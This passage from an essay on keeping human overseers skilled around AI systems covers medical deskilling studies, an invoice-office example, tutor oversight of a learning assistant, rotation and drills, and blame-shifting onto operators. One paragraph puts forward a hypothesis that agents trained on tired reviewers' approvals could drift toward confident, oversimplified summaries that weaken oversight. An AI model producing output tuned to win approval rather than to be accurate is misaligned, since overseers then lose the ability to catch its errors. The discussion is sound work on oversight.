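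When the clerks hand the work back, the restarted system may pay invoices that they have already paid. The clerks should mark each invoice they finish, and the system should compare its first batch after a restart with the bank's record before releasing the payments.

### Evidence that people lose skills

Whether clerks stay near six minutes depends on how fast their skills fade. The most discussed recent evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

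Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. One possible cause is a change in how they looked at the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an experiment in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

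But the study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. The association remained after adjusting for the recorded differences, but there may be unrecorded ones. The later group included more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often. That should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall more convincing. However, Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that change could be due to chance.

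*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says that seasonal or other trends could also have contributed. This was the only study in which the review found direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

A newer trial in Norway did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

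| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last period, and they may have been improving anyway as they gained experience.

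Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why the two studies had different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, who did no better with the AI than without it, may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

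Other studies are more hopeful. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI was introduced, though general learning over that time could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better by themselves, but it included only six doctors.

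The invoice office is closer to the Polish case, because its clerks would have to take over midway through a week of working with AI. If their skill took a month to return, it would be little help in a three-day outage. Doing some work unassisted may not prevent a loss of skill either. The Polish doctors averaged 34 of the unassisted examinations each in the three months after the AI arrived, and their detection rate still fell. The office should therefore measure how well its clerks work without the system, rather than assume a little practice is enough.

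### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need to take over from it. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents in their August 2026 paper, claiming that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities the overseer needs. Someone who mostly reads an agent's results has fewer occasions to look for evidence, question an answer or work through a problem. An experienced overseer gradually loses her skill at the task and her sense of what is normal, and a beginner may never acquire them, which makes mistakes harder to recognise.

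Mitchell and colleagues add that tired overseers could change the agent itself. Developers often train models on people's approvals, or use approvals to judge how well an agent is working. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next overseer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

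Their position paper collects other people's findings, some of them from tasks unlike overseeing an agent, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It makes a good case that the danger is real, but it doesn't show how fast an overseer's skills decline or whether they recover. The Norwegian trial suggests that decline is not inevitable, at least for a visual skill that doctors keep using.

In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a plan that is still running. They partly agree with critics who say that better tools will solve the problem, but answer that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session or give a person expertise she lacks. They add that nobody has yet shown that better-aligned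 AI will make oversight unnecessary, as some expect, and that current laws require oversight anyway.

Their remedies include regular work without AI, breaks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. They also suggest that the overseer record her own answer before seeing the agent's. If the clerks did this for all 150 flagged invoices, each invoice would take six minutes instead of three, adding 7.5 hours of work a day. The audit already uses this method on a smaller scale.

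Another remedy is to keep the overseer from benefiting when she approves the agent's work. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of invoices paid has a reason not to hold any. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers speed up or disagree less over time, but they warn that employers could use such records for surveillance. Clerks who know the manager grades them on reading time can also leave each invoice open longer.

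### Skills that people can let go

Keeping every old skill would take a lot of effort, and some skills are not worth it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a medical article, argues that AI can take over repetitive work such as documentation, billing and scheduling. It also acknowledges the concern that early-career doctors who rely too much on AI may never learn essential clinical skills. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* treats some loss of skill as inevitable as work becomes more efficient, and gives electronic health records and clinical guidelines as earlier examples. But all the interviewees who were introducing AI into eye care saw over-reliance as a risk.

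A skill is worth keeping if people need it to recognise a bad result, stop the process safely or run it during an outage. The office's clerks no longer need to type amounts quickly if the backup program can read most invoices. They still need to know what a normal bill from each large supplier looks like, how to trace a duplicate, which suppliers cannot wait for their money and how to release a payment by hand. The skills worth keeping can change when the fallback changes. If the office dropped the backup program, fast typing would become useful again.

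### What eight tutors found hard about overseeing

People also have to care enough about the work to keep using their skills. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who had the expertise to oversee their university's learning assistant and mostly found the workload manageable. But the repetition bothered them, as did their doubt about whether their corrections mattered. One said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because helping students gave a tutor's job its meaning.

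In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface in five ways and revised the assistant's instructions using the tutors' earlier feedback.

| Change | What it improved | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors could concentrate on the more interesting ones | The work was still repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | A sense of community | Tutors wanted contact with students too |
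| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors learned how they were doing | The comments came too rarely |
| Messages to students | Tutors could correct a particular mistake directly | Students could not reply |
| A list of conversations saved for later | Tutors could discuss hard cases with others | Little need for it otherwise |
| An assistant revised to give shorter explanations and less revealing hints | The purpose of the work became clearer | Later corrections still had no visible effect |

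All but one of the tutors reported feeling more competent at the task than before, and the other's rating stayed the same. Their ratings of how connected they felt did not rise in the same way, although they praised the sharing page. Perhaps the page made them notice what was missing. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, so some of its appeal may have been novelty.

The tutors noticed that they had given contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard for what the assistant should do. No interface could provide that standard, and Faas and colleagues conclude that the teaching team or another responsible body has to set it. The invoice clerks would have the same problem if one approved a three-euro difference from the order and the other rejected it. The manager has to set a limit, or the system will receive opposite corrections for identical cases.

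### Rotation, feedback and practice

The office can avoid some of these problems by rotating the clerks' tasks during the day. If one clerk did all the reviewing, she would look at flagged invoices for 7.5 hours without a change of task. If the two swap at midday, each reviews for 3.75 hours and audits for 2.5 hours. Shorter turns may be better still, since attention can fade within half an hour. The reserves can take a turn every month, which gives them practice and lets the clerks do something else.

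Each correction should lead to a short report on its effect. On Friday, a clerk might read: "You stopped a duplicate payment of 640 euros on Tuesday. We changed the rule for this supplier, and its next 12 invoices had the right code." If nobody changed the rule, the report should include that and the reason. The tutors wanted to see such results, and a clerk who sees them also learns which kinds of correction are worth her time.

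The two clerks each process ten invoices a day entirely by hand for practice. At six minutes an invoice, this takes two hours a day in total, 2% of the time the office spent before automation. The clerks already practise reading, matching and coding in the audit, so counting 20 of its 50 invoices as practice would save most of those two hours. But the audited invoices come from the low-risk group and are mostly easy, so some of the 20 should be difficult ones. The clerks should also enter the payments themselves, because the audit leaves out that step.

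The office can also measure how well clerks work without AI by recording each clerk's errors and times on the hand-processed invoices. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* recommends testing clinicians periodically on comparable cases without AI, because a good result with AI can come from sound reasoning, from the AI's help or from mistakes that happen to cancel out. If the average time per invoice rises from six minutes to nine, the manager knows that the office would finish 107 invoices a day during an outage instead of 160.

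A drill tests the parts of a takeover that daily practice doesn't cover. Twice a year, the manager stops the system for two hours without warning. She records how long the clerks take to hold the payments, find the last invoice the system finished and start work from the list of urgent suppliers. They should process about 40 invoices by hand in the two hours. The drill ends when the system has restarted without paying any of those invoices again.

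### Responsibility and the moral crumple zone

Even a well-drilled clerk can't prevent an error if she has no way to see or stop it. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers can end up responsible for outcomes they could not influence. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

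Suppose the clerk approves a change of bank details after seeing only the supplier's letter and a green tick, and 18,400 euros go to a fraudster. The log shows her name beside the approval, but not who designed a screen without the old telephone number or who gave her 150 invoices to review and time for only 120.

Ahmed reports that the researcher Kate Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies' practice of answering complaints by blaming the algorithm. Crawford wants audits that trace an agent's work from beginning to end and establish who was responsible for what went wrong.

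The office can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong by writing down, for each kind of error, who could see it, how much time that person would have, and which control would let them prevent it. A clerk who has the old telephone number, enough time and a hold button is responsible for making the call. If she lacks any of these, the manager remains responsible until he or she provides what is missing or takes the decision away from the clerk.
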